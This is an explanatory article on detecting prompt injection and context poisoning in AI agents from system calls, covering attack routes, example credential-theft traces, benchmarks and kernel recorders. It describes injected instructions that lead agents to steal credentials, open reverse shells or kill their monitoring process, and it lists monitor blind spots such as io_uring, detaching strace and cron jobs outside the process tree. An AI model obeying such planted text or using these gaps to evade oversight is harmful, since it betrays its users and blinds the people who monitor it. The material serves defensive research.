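# Detecting Prompt Injection and Context Poisoning in AI Agents from System Calls and Other Runtime Behaviour

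## Agents, injected instructions and system calls

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, other software carries the action out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. People now give agents access to shells, files, email and company systems. During a task, an agent reads a lot of text that its user didn't write, and some of it may come from an attacker. Indirect prompt injection is the planting of instructions in content the agent reads during its task, which the model follows as if they came from the user. Context poisoning is a broader term for planting any false or hostile text in what the model reads, including text that stays in its memory or tool descriptions for later sessions. Most defences inspect the text. A newer approach is to monitor which programs then start on the machine, which files they open and where they connect.

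### One turn of the loop

OpenClaw, for example, is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes how it handles a request. The user sends the request through a chat service such as Telegram or Slack. An adapter checks the sender against a list and passes the message to a central broker, which starts a run of the agent. The agent's software then assembles the text for the model from a file of standing instructions, the instruction files of any installed "skills" (third-party add-ons), the earlier conversation and the new request. The model's context is all the text it reads before its next step.

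The model can only return text. To act, it outputs a tool call, which is a structured request to do something such as run a command or fetch a page. OpenClaw handles some calls inside its own process, including file reads and web fetches. It forwards others to a helper process on the user's machine, which checks the command against an allowlist, checks whether the user has approved it, and runs it. The command may run in a container (an isolated environment) or directly in the host's shell with full access to files and processes. Its output goes back into the context, and the model processes the whole context again to generate the next step.

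### Why a model follows text it was only meant to read

Telephone networks once had a similar problem. They carried voices and control signals on the same line, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) recounts how a system introduced in the 1980s fixed this by moving the commands to a separate channel. Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a command into a field meant for data. Parameterised queries solved it by making the database engine treat anything entered in the field as data.

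Language models have no such second channel. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score a CV. The candidate has hidden a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. A database engine treats a query and a name as different kinds of thing, but the model treats both the recruiter's request and the candidate's line as text from which to predict the next token, a small piece of text. Developers can train a model to give priority to the user, or mark which passages are data, but the underlying technology still has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. David C therefore thinks that prompt injection may never be fully fixed in the way SQL injection was.

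That argument is based on how models work and doesn't show how often attacks succeed, which varies widely between models. Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026) attacked four undefended models in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*. The attacks succeeded 97.3% of the time against GPT-5.1 and 8.1% of the time against Claude Opus 4.7.

Early work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the person typing. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker could instead put instructions in text the model retrieves, which they named indirect prompt injection. Bing Chat, for example, could read the page open in the user's browser and followed instructions written there in text the user couldn't see. The attacker needed no access to the model or the victim's machine, and often only had to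 state a goal because the model could work out the steps. Greshake and colleagues compared processing untrusted retrieved text to executing arbitrary code.

This is dangerous in an agent because it lets an attacker who can only write a web page use the agent's access to the user's files and passwords. Security engineers have long called a program a confused deputy when an outsider tricks it into using its authority on the outsider's behalf.

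### Where hostile text gets in

Much of the exposure comes from material that the agent reads once, for the current task. Greshake and colleagues listed web pages, which an attacker can push up the search rankings, along with emails, code repositories and personal documents. Tool results and even file names can also carry injected instructions. The injected passage can be short, because it may only instruct the model to fetch a longer one. In CVE-2025-53773, a vulnerability in GitHub Copilot's agent mode, the agent read instructions in a source file or an issue, edited a settings file so that commands ran without the user's confirmation, and then ran the attacker's command.

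Other text is in the context from the start of every session. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which a tool server sends the agent a manifest: each tool's name, a plain-language description and the inputs it takes. The model reads the descriptions to decide which tool to use, so whoever writes a description adds text to the context. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a mild example, a tool for checking the state of a code repository whose description adds that the model should always call a second tool as well. Memory files work in a similar way. An agent that saves a poisoned note to its memory will read it again in later sessions. Retrieval stores, the document collections that an agent searches, can hold a hostile passage until a query brings it up. OpenClaw's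 skills enter the context at the start of a session as trusted instructions.

The lasting forms of attack are hard to detect because the agent may act on the text in a different session, days after it arrived. A recording of the later session would include the theft but not the planting of the text.

### Injected text, tampered tools and malicious users

King and colleagues describe three kinds of attacker who could be responsible if a file of cloud credentials leaves the user's machine while an agent is working. They recorded examples of each for ACE (Agent Cross-Layer Evidence), a collection of 4,047 agent sessions that pairs each session's system calls with its transcript.

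An attacker may plant an instruction in a document that the agent reads, leading the model to choose a command the user never wanted. The tools work as designed, but the transcript contains a tool call that the user's request does not explain.

Or the attacker controls a tool. Users install MCP packages from public indexes that nobody audits, and an altered package can read the credentials and send them away whenever the agent uses it for an ordinary job. Nobody has deceived the model in this case. It made a sensible tool call, and the theft took place inside the tool's own process, where the transcript does not reach. (A tampered package may also carry a poisoned description. That text does enter the context, so the package is then a means of context poisoning as well.)

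The remaining possibility is that the user asked for the theft, perhaps disguised as an innocent task. The agent is then following its user's instructions. This is misuse, and a model may refuse, but no outsider has manipulated the context.

All three attacks can produce the same system calls, in which a process opens the credentials file, connects to a server and sends the contents. Only the planted document manipulates the context. Benchmarks mix these cases, which affects what their scores mean. Tampered MCP servers account for about half of ACE's sessions, so a high score on ACE shows that a detector recognises malicious sessions, many of which involve no injected text. Kashyap and colleagues' benchmark, ORBIT, comes closer to testing whether a detector recognises context manipulation, but in 15 of its 126 attack scenarios the hostile instruction is in the user's own task.

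An intruder can also make an agent's machine misbehave without prompt injection, by exploiting ordinary software flaws. Of 470 security advisories that researchers filed against OpenClaw between January and April 2026, Suwansathit and colleagues assign 121 to the central broker and only 11 to the context window. Advisories count reported flaws, not attacks, so the small number for the context window doesn't show that injection is rare.

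### System calls and the process tree

A program on Linux can reach the disk or the network only through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. Each request to the kernel is a system call. The manual page *syscalls(2)* lists several hundred, and three come up often in work on agents: openat opens a file, execve starts a program and connect makes a network connection.

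Take a harmless command, `cat /dev/null`, which prints the contents of a file that is always empty. The model asks for it in a tool call, and the agent's software hands it to a shell. The shell makes a copy of itself, and the copy, as Princeton's *Processes* lecture explains, overwrites itself with the requested program. On Linux the overwriting is the work of execve: the process stays, and a new program takes the place of the old one inside it. Now cat is running, and it asks the kernel for the file. *strace(1)*, the manual page for a standard tracing tool, happens to use this very command as its example and prints the request like this:

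`open("/dev/null", O_RDONLY) = 3`

The line gives the name of the call, its arguments in parentheses and the value the kernel returned. O_RDONLY means that cat opens the file only for reading. The 3 is the number cat will use to refer to the open file; 0, 1 and 2 already refer to its input, output and error messages. If the file had not existed, the line would have shown -1 and an error code. (Current programs usually make the same request through openat.) cat then reads, gets no data and exits.

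The agent started the shell, and the shell started cat. The agent's process and all its descendants form the process tree. A monitor has to follow the whole tree because the agent's own process seldom performs the actions that matter. Some tools run outside the tree, as services on another company's server. The local machine makes a network connection to the server, and the rest of the work happens there. The model usually runs remotely too.

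A trace is the time-ordered record of a session's system calls or tool calls. Kernel-level evidence is the information in the system-call trace. Application-level evidence is the transcript, including the prompts, tool descriptions and tool calls. Kernel-level evidence is much finer-grained because one tool call can set off hundreds of system calls. An average session in ACE has about 3,500 recorded events.

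### Judging the action instead of the wording

An attacker can rephrase an instruction endlessly. Kashyap and colleagues cite experiments in which replacing letters with digits got an instruction past commercial filters, in some cases every time, while the target model still followed it. But stealing a file requires some process to open it and send it somewhere, however the instruction is worded. The central idea of this line of work is therefore to judge what the agent does, whatever wording caused it. Kashyap and colleagues used that idea to build Argus, a defence that watches an agent's system calls from the kernel and stops those that do not fit the user's request.

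A check on actions does not depend on how an injected instruction is worded, but an attacker can still choose among many ways to copy a file, and some will look more ordinary than others.

A more basic problem is that a hijacked agent can make the same system calls as an uncompromised one. An agent may open a private key because the user wants to publish some code, or because a web page told it to steal the key, and the kernel receives the same request. King and colleagues compared 1,225 harmless sessions in ACE with 1,358 malicious ones. The median session of either kind started programs 7 times and contacted 11 distinct external addresses. The median number of file openings was 633 for the harmless sessions and 674 for the malicious ones. The two groups differed clearly only among extreme sessions. At the 99th percentile, a harmless session started programs 63 times and a malicious one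 23,453 times, presumably because some of the attacks run commands in a loop to exhaust the machine. A quiet theft needs only a few calls among thousands. These counts suggest that hijacked agents are not generally busier than uncompromised ones, but they don't show which files a process opened or in what order things happened, so a finer test might still tell the two apart.

The manipulation itself does not stand out either, because at that point the machine has only received some text. Suwansathit and colleagues treat it as a separate stage of an attack, in which the adversary changes what the model believes without executing any code. Every later system call may also be ordinary if, for example, the injected instruction is to put a false figure in a report that the user requested.

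### Measuring success and failure

The attack success rate is the share of attack runs in which the injected instruction achieves its effect. If 20 runs contain an injection telling the agent to send out a file, and the agent does so in 5 of them, the rate is 25%. The rate reflects both the model and the defence, so a low rate may simply mean that the model refused. It also depends on how researchers count successes. Kashyap and colleagues ran each scenario five times and counted the attack as successful if it worked at least once. Under that rule, an attack with a 20% chance of working in each run would succeed in about 67% of scenarios, assuming the runs are independent.

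The false positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that a detector flags. ORBIT has 43 harmless scenarios. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, Argus raised a false alarm in 2 of them, a rate of 4.7%. With so few scenarios, this estimate is imprecise. Even zero alarms in 43 independent sessions would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 7%. When attacks are rare, even a low false positive rate can leave an analyst with mostly false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 sessions are malicious, a detector that catches 9 of the 10 and has a false positive rate of 5% will raise about 59 alarms, about 50 of them false.

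Many detectors give each session a score and let the user decide how high a score should trigger an alarm. Researchers compare such detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious session scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For example, if three malicious sessions score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, there are twelve pairs of one malicious and one harmless session. The malicious session scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. A tie would count as half. King and colleagues treat 0.75 as the threshold for acceptable discrimination.

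Even with a good AUROC, the user has to choose an alarm threshold. At a threshold of 0.65, the detector in this example catches two of the three attacks and flags no harmless sessions. Catching the third attack would require a threshold of 0.4 or below, which would also flag one in four harmless sessions.

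## What an injected instruction looks like as system calls

Kashyap and colleagues illustrate a hijacked session with a small example. A user asks an agent to fix the failing test in a project folder, `~/proj`. One of the files that the agent reads contains a planted instruction to upload the user's Amazon Web Services (AWS) credentials to an outside server. Reduced to its main steps, the trace looks like this:

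```
4131  python  openat   src/test_app.py, to read
4138  python  openat   src/app.py, to write
4140  pip     connect  PyPI, port 443
4155  cat     openat   ~/.aws/credentials, to read
4155  cat     pipe     output goes to process 4156, curl
4156  curl    connect  an outside server
```

The number on each line is a process ID, and all of these processes descend from the agent's own, 4120. A full trace would be far longer because Python opens many library files each time it starts and the agent contacts its model provider before every step.

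### From the failing test to the stolen key

On the first line, Python opens the test file. The agent has to read the failing test to fix it, so the legitimate task fully explains this line. The line would be the same if the file contained the planted instruction.

Python then opens a source file for writing. The user asked for a repair, so they expect the code to change. The openat call identifies the file but doesn't show whether the new code repairs the fault or adds a back door.

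Next, pip, the program that installs Python packages, connects to the public package index, PyPI. The user never mentioned a package, but tests often fail because one is missing. Because pip encrypts its request, the connect call doesn't show which package pip is requesting. An instruction to install a malicious package could produce the same line.

The task does not readily explain the fourth line, in which cat opens the credentials file. Some tests need cloud credentials, but the Python process running the test would normally open the file itself, through Amazon's library. No test requires a separate cat command to print the contents. An agent might still run one while investigating a login error, so the line is unusual but doesn't prove an attack.

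Agents also collect secrets without any attacker. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it gathered all the variables on the machine and leaked live passwords. A monitor that treated every read of secrets as proof of injection would have wrongly classified this incident as an attack. It might also have missed part of the collection, because a program holds its own environment variables in memory and can read them without a system call.

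On the fifth line, the shell pipes the output of cat into curl, a program that transfers data to and from web addresses. Agents often use pipes, for example to search a log file for errors, but piping a credentials file into a network program has almost no legitimate use when the task is to fix a test. The link is easy to miss in a raw trace because, after opening the file, cat writes to its standard output and curl reads from its standard input, and neither of those calls names the file. A monitor therefore has to track how the shell connected the two processes.

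The last line is ordinary on its own. Agents use curl to download documentation and data, and a connect call shows the address and port but not which way the data will flow. The connection looks like theft only because of the two lines before it. Argus stops the curl process here because nothing in the user's request accounts for the upload.

Even reading a secret and then sending data can be harmless. When the agent opens a file with its own file-reading tool, the contents go into the context, which the agent's process sends to the model provider on the next turn. The system calls are again an openat on the file followed by a transmission to an outside address. The curl line is suspicious because of its destination, a server that the agent doesn't need in order to run and that the user didn't ask it to contact.

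King and colleagues print an excerpt from a session in which a process steals credentials in about five milliseconds. It opens the credentials file, reads 412 bytes, connects to an outside address and sends 512 bytes. The excerpt shows the start of the upload in readable text. A program that uploads over HTTPS encrypts the data before it makes the send call, so a trace would usually show only the destination and the number of bytes.

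### Other attacks and the calls that mark them

An injected instruction can ask for many things besides a stolen key. King and colleagues sort the attacks in ACE by the action that a recorder can observe, whatever route the attack took to reach the agent. They call each group a mechanic and define 12 of them. Eight involve a recognisable action on the machine:

| Mechanic | Calls that mark it | Ways in that ACE tests |
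|---|---|---|
| Shell command after reading content | openat and read on the content, then execve of a shell | Tampered tool, file, web page, user's prompt, memory file |
| Direct credential read | openat on a credentials file, then connect and sendto | Tampered tool, file, user's prompt, memory file |
| Silent logging of secrets | openat on a credentials file, then write to a log or hidden temporary file, sometimes with an upload later | Tampered tool |
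| Network redirection | connect to an address other than the usual one | Tampered tool |
| Write ordered by planted text | openat for writing, then write, on a file the user did not ask to change | Tampered tool, file, user's prompt, memory file |
| Resource exhaustion | Thousands of execve, clone or connect calls | Tampered tool, the agent's built-in tools |
| Log tampering | openat and write on an audit log | Tampered tool |
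| Persistence | openat and write on a file that the agent will load again later | Tampered tool |

King and colleagues describe the calls for the first three rows. For most of the other rows they describe the action, and the calls in the table follow from how Linux carries it out. The remaining four mechanics consist mainly of changes to text: hostile tool descriptions, altered tool input formats, planted references in retrieved documents and manipulation of the agent's preferences.

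Resource exhaustion is the easiest to see and probably explains most of the extreme counts among ACE's malicious sessions. At the 99th percentile, a malicious session made 93,907 connect calls and a harmless one made 259. For openat, the figures were 235,186 and 7,652.

Network redirection, by contrast, involves no unusual call. The tool connects to a different server than it normally does, which is detectable only if the usual address is known. At the 90th percentile, harmless sessions reached 13 distinct outside addresses and malicious ones reached 20, so one extra address would not stand out.

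Starting a shell is ordinary too, since Claude Code, the agent in ACE, starts one whenever it runs a command. It also opens system files such as `/etc/passwd` during routine lookups and writes hidden temporary files. The first mechanic therefore depends on the order of events, in which the agent reads some content and then starts a shell for a command the user never wanted. But a well-behaved agent makes calls in the same order when it reads a project's build guide and runs the commands in it. Both agents are following instructions they found in a file, and they differ in whether the user would have approved of the command.

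File writes are similarly difficult to judge because almost every coding task involves them, so a monitor has to know which files the user wanted changed. To detect persistence, it also has to know which files the agent will load in a later session.

### Ways in, refusals and failed attacks

The last column of the table lists only the routes that King and colleagues tested, and other routes may work. In a smaller companion collection with a different model, Mistral's Devstral 2, they also delivered silent logging, network redirection and log tampering through the user's own prompt.

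Many of these actions can happen without injected text. Of the 82 malicious MCP server versions in ACE, 52 leave the tool descriptions unchanged. Some of those 52 inject instructions through the tool's results, but others read a credentials file while doing a legitimate job.

When an injected instruction arrives through a memory file, the trace begins with the agent reading its own memory, which it also does in harmless sessions.

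An injection may also fail. King and colleagues tried a web page that told the agent to send data to an attacker's address, and two attacks that chained web content with file operations. The agent's model, Claude Haiku 4.5, refused all three every time, though a different model might have complied. The trace held no attack calls, even though hostile text had entered the context.

Attacks also failed often in the shell-command group. They took effect in 264 sessions, but in another 225 the agent used the poisoned material without the expected effect appearing. King and colleagues leave those 225 out of their scoring because they are ambiguous. The patterns in the table therefore describe successful attacks and give an investigator little help in finding poisoned content that the model read and ignored, which could still mislead the next agent that reads it.

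The labels also depend partly on the system calls themselves. For 127 of ACE's 141 malicious designs, King and colleagues wrote a test of whether the attack took effect. The test uses only system calls in 70 designs and relies at least partly on the transcript or tool descriptions in the other 57. The remaining 14 designs have no test because their attacks leave no signature in any of these sources. When a test uses only system calls, a session counts as malicious because certain calls appeared in it, so such sessions contain those calls by definition.

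In ORBIT, Kashyap and colleagues' benchmark, some planted text tells the agent to find the monitoring program and shut it down, an action that ACE lacks. The trace would show a program listing the running processes and then a kill call, which sends a signal to another process, in this case one outside the agent's own process tree. Agents sometimes have legitimate reasons to list processes. Both false alarms that Argus raised with Claude Sonnet 4.6 came from harmless tasks in this part of the benchmark.

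### Incidents on the developer's machine

An attack exploiting CVE-2025-53773, the GitHub Copilot vulnerability, would have left most of its evidence on the local machine. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* reports that the attack switches off confirmations by editing the project's `settings.json` file and could give the attacker full control of the developer's computer. MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025) listed no exploitation as of 13 August 2025, so any trace of the attack is a reconstruction from the disclosure.

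The trace would have held a read of the poisoned source file, a write to the settings file and then an execve call for the attacker's command. If the instruction came from an online issue, a network connection would replace the read. The write is the most informative call. A change to this file followed by a command that nobody confirmed would be a strong warning, even though agents edit project files constantly and developers do ask them to change settings. However, system calls don't record whether a confirmation box appeared. Copilot also works inside a code editor that saves the developer's own changes, so a monitor might struggle to tell whose write it was. The recording method that King and colleagues used does not cover agents embedded in editors.

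An attack demonstrated by Mozilla's 0DIN security group would probably be easier to catch. eWeek reported in *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) that a repository that looked clean could lead Claude Code to open a reverse shell, which is a shell on the victim's machine that connects out to the attacker and takes commands over that connection. The trace would show a shell with an outside connection and then a series of execve calls. Because the attacker can issue commands without the model once the connection is open, those later execve calls would have no matching tool calls in the transcript, and comparing the two records should expose them.

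Tenet Security's "agentjacking" attacks likewise trick coding agents into running arbitrary code (Muncaster, *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, 2026). Any program that the code starts on the local machine would appear below the agent in the process tree. *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a flaw in which hostile content in a workspace took effect only after the user opened the workspace and sent the agent a message. The malicious calls would therefore begin while the agent was handling a genuine request, so their timing might not look odd.

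### Incidents on a remote service

The GitHub issue attack of May 2025 would have left far less on the user's machine. Invariant Labs, in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), showed that an attacker could file an issue in a public repository, wait for the owner's agent to read it, and so get the agent to leak data from the owner's private repositories. The attacker worded the issue as a friendly suggestion. According to Willison's post, also titled *GitHub MCP Exploited*, the attacker complained that the project's author was not widely recognised, then asked the agent to read the README files in all the author's repositories and add a chapter of new text. *Attack via GitHub MCP server* (heise online) explains that the attack needed no bug in the MCP server, because the agent worked through the user's own account and so could reach the private material.

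The private files were on GitHub's computers, so no process on the user's machine had to open them. If the MCP server ran locally, a trace would have shown the server starting and some encrypted connections to GitHub. A legitimate request to look through the open issues would produce the same calls to the same address, though perhaps fewer of them. The transcript would have been much more useful, because its tool calls would name private repositories that the user had not mentioned. Kashyap and colleagues cite this kind of attack as a reason for concern about injection, but a kernel monitor on the user's machine would have recorded little evidence of it.

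The service itself has access to more information. GitHub (2025) added a check to its hosted MCP server that scans tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. This can stop a password from being posted on a public page. Private text that contains no password or token, such as the description of an unreleased product, would presumably get through.

Other development services carry the same risk. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that hidden text in Microsoft's Azure DevOps can steer agents into accessing sensitive data with the developer's permissions. If that data stays on Microsoft's servers, the local trace would again consist mostly of connections to a service the developer uses every day.

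*Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that in December 2026, Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool returned errors from the company's own systems containing instructions for AI agents. A developer found them after about an hour of ordinary cloud queries. The reply was a 7,153-byte block of text that contained instructions to provide the computer's login name, the user's Git email address, the machine's public IP address, and the agent's model, task and current instructions. Alibaba Cloud called this a countermeasure against automated abuse and said it would stop returning such prompts. The developer sent none of the information, and there is no evidence that any agent complied.

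On a Linux machine, receiving this text would have looked like any other cloud query, in which the agent starts the tool and the tool connects to Alibaba Cloud and receives a reply. The developer repeated the requests with a separate program and found a valid certificate for the provider's own domain, so a check on that destination would have found nothing wrong. If an agent had obeyed, it might have run a command to find the login name, opened the Git settings and connected to the address given in the prompt. Coding agents read Git settings whenever they commit code, so opening them would not have stood out. The agent's task and instructions were already in its context, so it could have sent them without opening a file, and the only local sign would have been the outgoing connection.

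## Recording system calls and linking them to the agent's messages

A full record of an agent's session contains the system calls made by its process tree and the messages the agent exchanges with the model. Separate sensors collect the calls and the messages. Other software then has to work out which session each call belongs to and, if possible, which message led to it.

### strace

strace relies on ptrace, a Linux facility that lets one process stop and inspect another. When the traced process makes a system call, the kernel pauses it and switches to strace, which reads the call's name and arguments. The kernel then carries out the call and pauses the process again so that strace can read the result. With the `-f` option, strace also attaches to every child process and so covers the whole tree.

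These pauses slow the traced program a lot. By default, strace pauses the program twice at every system call, even when the user wants to see only one kind of call, according to the FOSDEM conference slides *strace seccomp bpf* (2020). *Introducing strace --seccomp-bpf* (2019) describes a newer option that puts a small filter in the kernel, so that calls the user didn't ask to see run without a pause.

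King and colleagues recorded ACE with strace, logging 15 system calls for starting and ending processes, working with files, and exchanging data over the network. Each line of the log has a timestamp in microseconds and up to 256 bytes of each text argument, which is enough for most paths but cuts off longer messages. The 15 calls don't include kill, so the log would not directly show an agent sending a signal to shut down a monitor.

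In ACE, strace runs inside the same container as the agent. King and colleagues gave each container SYS_PTRACE, the permission to trace processes, which a hijacked agent could try to use to detach strace. The attempt would appear in the log because ptrace is one of the 15 recorded calls, but the detectors' features leave it out.

### eBPF programs in the kernel

eBPF lets an administrator load small programs into a running kernel. The kernel first checks that a program will finish and will touch only memory it is allowed to use. The administrator attaches the program to a hook, which is a point in the kernel's code, and the kernel runs it whenever a process gets there. The program copies the details of the event into a buffer, and ordinary software outside the kernel reads them later. The monitored process doesn't have to wait for a second process, as it does with strace.

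Many recorders use tracepoints, which are hooks that the kernel's developers keep stable from one version to the next. A tracepoint at the start of an openat call gives the path that the process asked for. The return value gives the opened file's descriptor number or shows that the call failed, so the recorder needs a second program at the exit and has to pair the two events. The recorder described in *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) discards failed operations so that it doesn't link a process to a file it never read. An investigator might still want to see some of these failures, such as a refused attempt to open a private key.

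The kernel has other hooks at the points where it checks whether an operation is allowed. By then it has worked out which file a path leads to and has its own copy of any network address, so a hostile program can't show the recorder one target and use another. A program attached to one of these security hooks can also block the operation. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that enforces rules on agents, using security hooks to block operations and tracepoints to observe them. Argus divides its hooks in a similar way.

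Loading these programs requires root access or an equivalent permission, but the agent can run as an ordinary user without either. A hijacked agent then can't simply unload the recorder, which is an advantage over running strace beside the agent.

The slowdown depends on how much work the programs do at each hook. On the machine used to test ActPlane, opening a file took 0.58 microseconds without it, 1.24 with one rule loaded and 13.4 with a hundred. Replaying an agent's tool actions took 1.9% longer with 32 rules, while compiling the Linux kernel took up to 8.4% longer. These figures include the time spent checking rules as well as recording. Agents slow down less than compilers because they spend most of their time waiting for the model, which takes 2 to 10 seconds per turn.

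Events can also get lost if the software outside the kernel reads them too slowly, because the buffer fills up and the kernel drops new ones. Recorders reduce this risk by having the kernel discard events from unrelated processes, but an attack that starts thousands of programs could still leave gaps in the record.

Some activity doesn't produce the expected system calls. A program can use a facility called io_uring to queue file and network operations in memory that it shares with the kernel, which carries them out without a separate system call for each. A program can also map a file into its own memory and read it there, which still produces an openat call but no calls for the reads. Cui and colleagues list both as blind spots of Agent-Warden.

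### Reading the messages before encryption

Before an agent's program sends a message to the model, it passes the unencrypted text to an encryption library, typically by calling SSL_write. It gets the decrypted reply by calling SSL_read. An administrator can attach eBPF programs to these two functions to copy the text without changing the agent or routing its traffic through a proxy.

The requests contain the model's whole context, including any planted instruction, and the replies contain its tool calls, so the probes provide application-level evidence without relying on the agent's own log. King and colleagues instead took ACE's transcripts from Claude Code's own output.

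Long messages arrive in pieces, which the recorder has to put back together. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recorder that keeps at most about 128 kilobytes of each captured piece and marks longer ones as incomplete. The recordings need protection because they hold prompts, file contents and possibly passwords in readable form.

### Working out which session a call belongs to

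A computer may run several agents alongside hundreds of other processes. To follow one agent, a recorder keeps a set of process IDs that starts with the agent's own. When a process in the set creates a child, the recorder adds the child's ID. An execve call doesn't change the set, because the process keeps its ID. When a process exits, the recorder removes its ID.

A recorder has to link processes to the agent as events happen, because the process tree may not show the connection later. If a parent process exits before its child, Linux assigns the child a new parent, often a system service. Linux also reuses process IDs, so a recorder that fails to remove an old ID may attribute an unrelated program's actions to the agent. In one of its two modes, Agent-Warden avoids this by attaching its mark to the kernel's record of the process, so the mark disappears when the process ends.

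Knowing the process is not always enough to know which file it used. In the command `cat notes.txt > /tmp/copy`, the shell creates a child process that opens `/tmp/copy` and gets the number 3 for it. The child calls dup2 to make number 1, its standard output, refer to the same file. It then runs cat, which writes to number 1 without naming `/tmp/copy`. To identify the file, Kashyap and colleagues keep a table of open files for each process. They copy the table when a process creates a child and update it when a process opens, duplicates or closes a file. The table also identifies the two ends of a pipe.

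King and colleagues ran each session in its own container, with its own strace and log, which avoided the problem of separating sessions. A process outside the container cannot descend from the agent inside it, so every line in the log belongs to that session.

They tested this by running three sessions at once, ten times. Each session ran a script that put a unique tag into its commands, file paths and written data. The 30 logs held 8,240 events, and no log contained another session's tag. Only 720 lines carried any tag, so a search for tags could have missed a misplaced line, but a separate check of which container each process belonged to agreed with the logs. The test was light, at about 275 events per session compared with roughly 3,500 in a real ACE session, but the result is still convincing because it follows from how containers work. It doesn't apply to two agents that share a container,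 and it doesn't show which of the agent's messages led to a particular call.

### AgentSight

In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to link system calls to the agent's messages. Their recorder collects two streams. The "intent stream" contains the prompts and replies, which eBPF programs copy from the encryption library. The "action stream" contains process events and selected system calls, including openat2 (a newer form of openat), connect and execve. A filter in the kernel keeps only events from the agent and its descendant processes.

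AgentSight then uses three signals to link an action to a reply from the model. The first is process descent, which connects the action to the agent but not to a particular message. The second is timing, which narrows the match to actions within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a reply. The third is whether the action's arguments match the reply's content. If the reply contains a web address and curl then starts with the same address, the reply probably led to the curl command.

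Timing and arguments don't always show which reply caused a system call. A long build starts new programs minutes after the reply that requested it, and when an agent runs several commands in parallel, there may be more than one plausible match. If the agent runs a script it wrote earlier, the reply may name the script but not the files it opens. Zheng and colleagues say the three signals together establish the cause "definitively", but they don't report how often the links are correct.

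After linking the events, AgentSight puts them into a log and sends it to a second language model with instructions to act as a security analyst. The model returns an explanation and a confidence score.

In the prompt injection test, Zheng and colleagues asked a coding agent to download and build a C project. The project's README file directed the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt contained an instruction, presented as a necessary build step, to read `/etc/passwd`, the system's list of user accounts, and send it to a collection server. The agent carried out the instruction. AgentSight recorded 521 events, from the web request to the upload, and merged them into 37. The second model gave the session a high attack score and flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its stated goal.

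The case shows that a recorder can capture an attack from the planted page to the stolen file, and that a second language model can recognise the attack in the combined record. It gives almost no information about reliability, because one success in one attempt is compatible with a detection rate as low as 5%. The test also included no harmless sessions, so the false positive rate is unknown, and a model that called every session an attack would have passed. Since harmless sessions also open `/etc/passwd`, the second model had to judge the upload and its purpose. The log may also contain the attacker's text, and Zheng and colleagues did not test whether that text could influence the second model as well.

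The other two cases were not attacks. In one, an agent kept repeating a web search with the same invalid arguments, and the second model identified the loop. In the other, AgentSight recorded six coding agents working together, and the recording showed that they sometimes delayed each other by locking files.

Bao and colleagues describe an attack that AgentSight would probably fail to link to the agent. An attacker gets the agent to add an hourly job to cron, the Linux service that runs programs on a schedule. The agent exits, and an hour later cron starts a script that connects to the attacker. AgentSight would miss the link because the script does not descend from the agent and runs long after the time window has closed. Bao and colleagues' own recorder, AgentLoupe, numbers each exchange with the model and stores that number with the files the agent writes. Any process that later opens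 one of those files is given the same number.

AgentLoupe traced the scheduled script back to the original exchange. It also traced a command in one session to an instruction that an earlier session had written into AGENTS.md. Bao and colleagues inferred from AgentSight's design that it would fail in both cases, but did not run it on either. They also did not measure how often AgentLoupe links unrelated events, so their results are case studies too.

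### What monitoring costs

Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code on three tasks with and without AgentSight, running each three times. Bao and colleagues later timed AgentSight and AgentLoupe on similar tasks, with five runs each. The table gives the increase in completion time.

| Task | AgentSight, as measured by Zheng and colleagues | AgentSight, as measured by Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe |
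|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

AgentSight's average overhead is 2.9% in both tests, although the results for individual tasks differ. With so few runs, variation in the model's response time could account for much of the difference. When Bao and colleagues turned off AgentLoupe's labelling, compilation was 0.1% faster than with no recorder at all, which can only be noise. Agent-Warden, which records only processes and files, added between 0.2% and 3.5% overhead to a synthetic workload. These overheads are small, but none includes the extra work of having a second model read the logs.

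### Where the sensors do not reach

The probes on encryption libraries fail most easily. Claude Code and Node.js have the library built into their own program files, so a probe on the system's copy records nothing. The documentation for eunomia-bpf's *AgentSight* explains that the recorder has to find the right functions inside each program instead. Programs written in Go or Rust may use encryption code that has no SSL_write function and needs its own probes. In all these cases, the recorder misses only the messages and still records the system calls.

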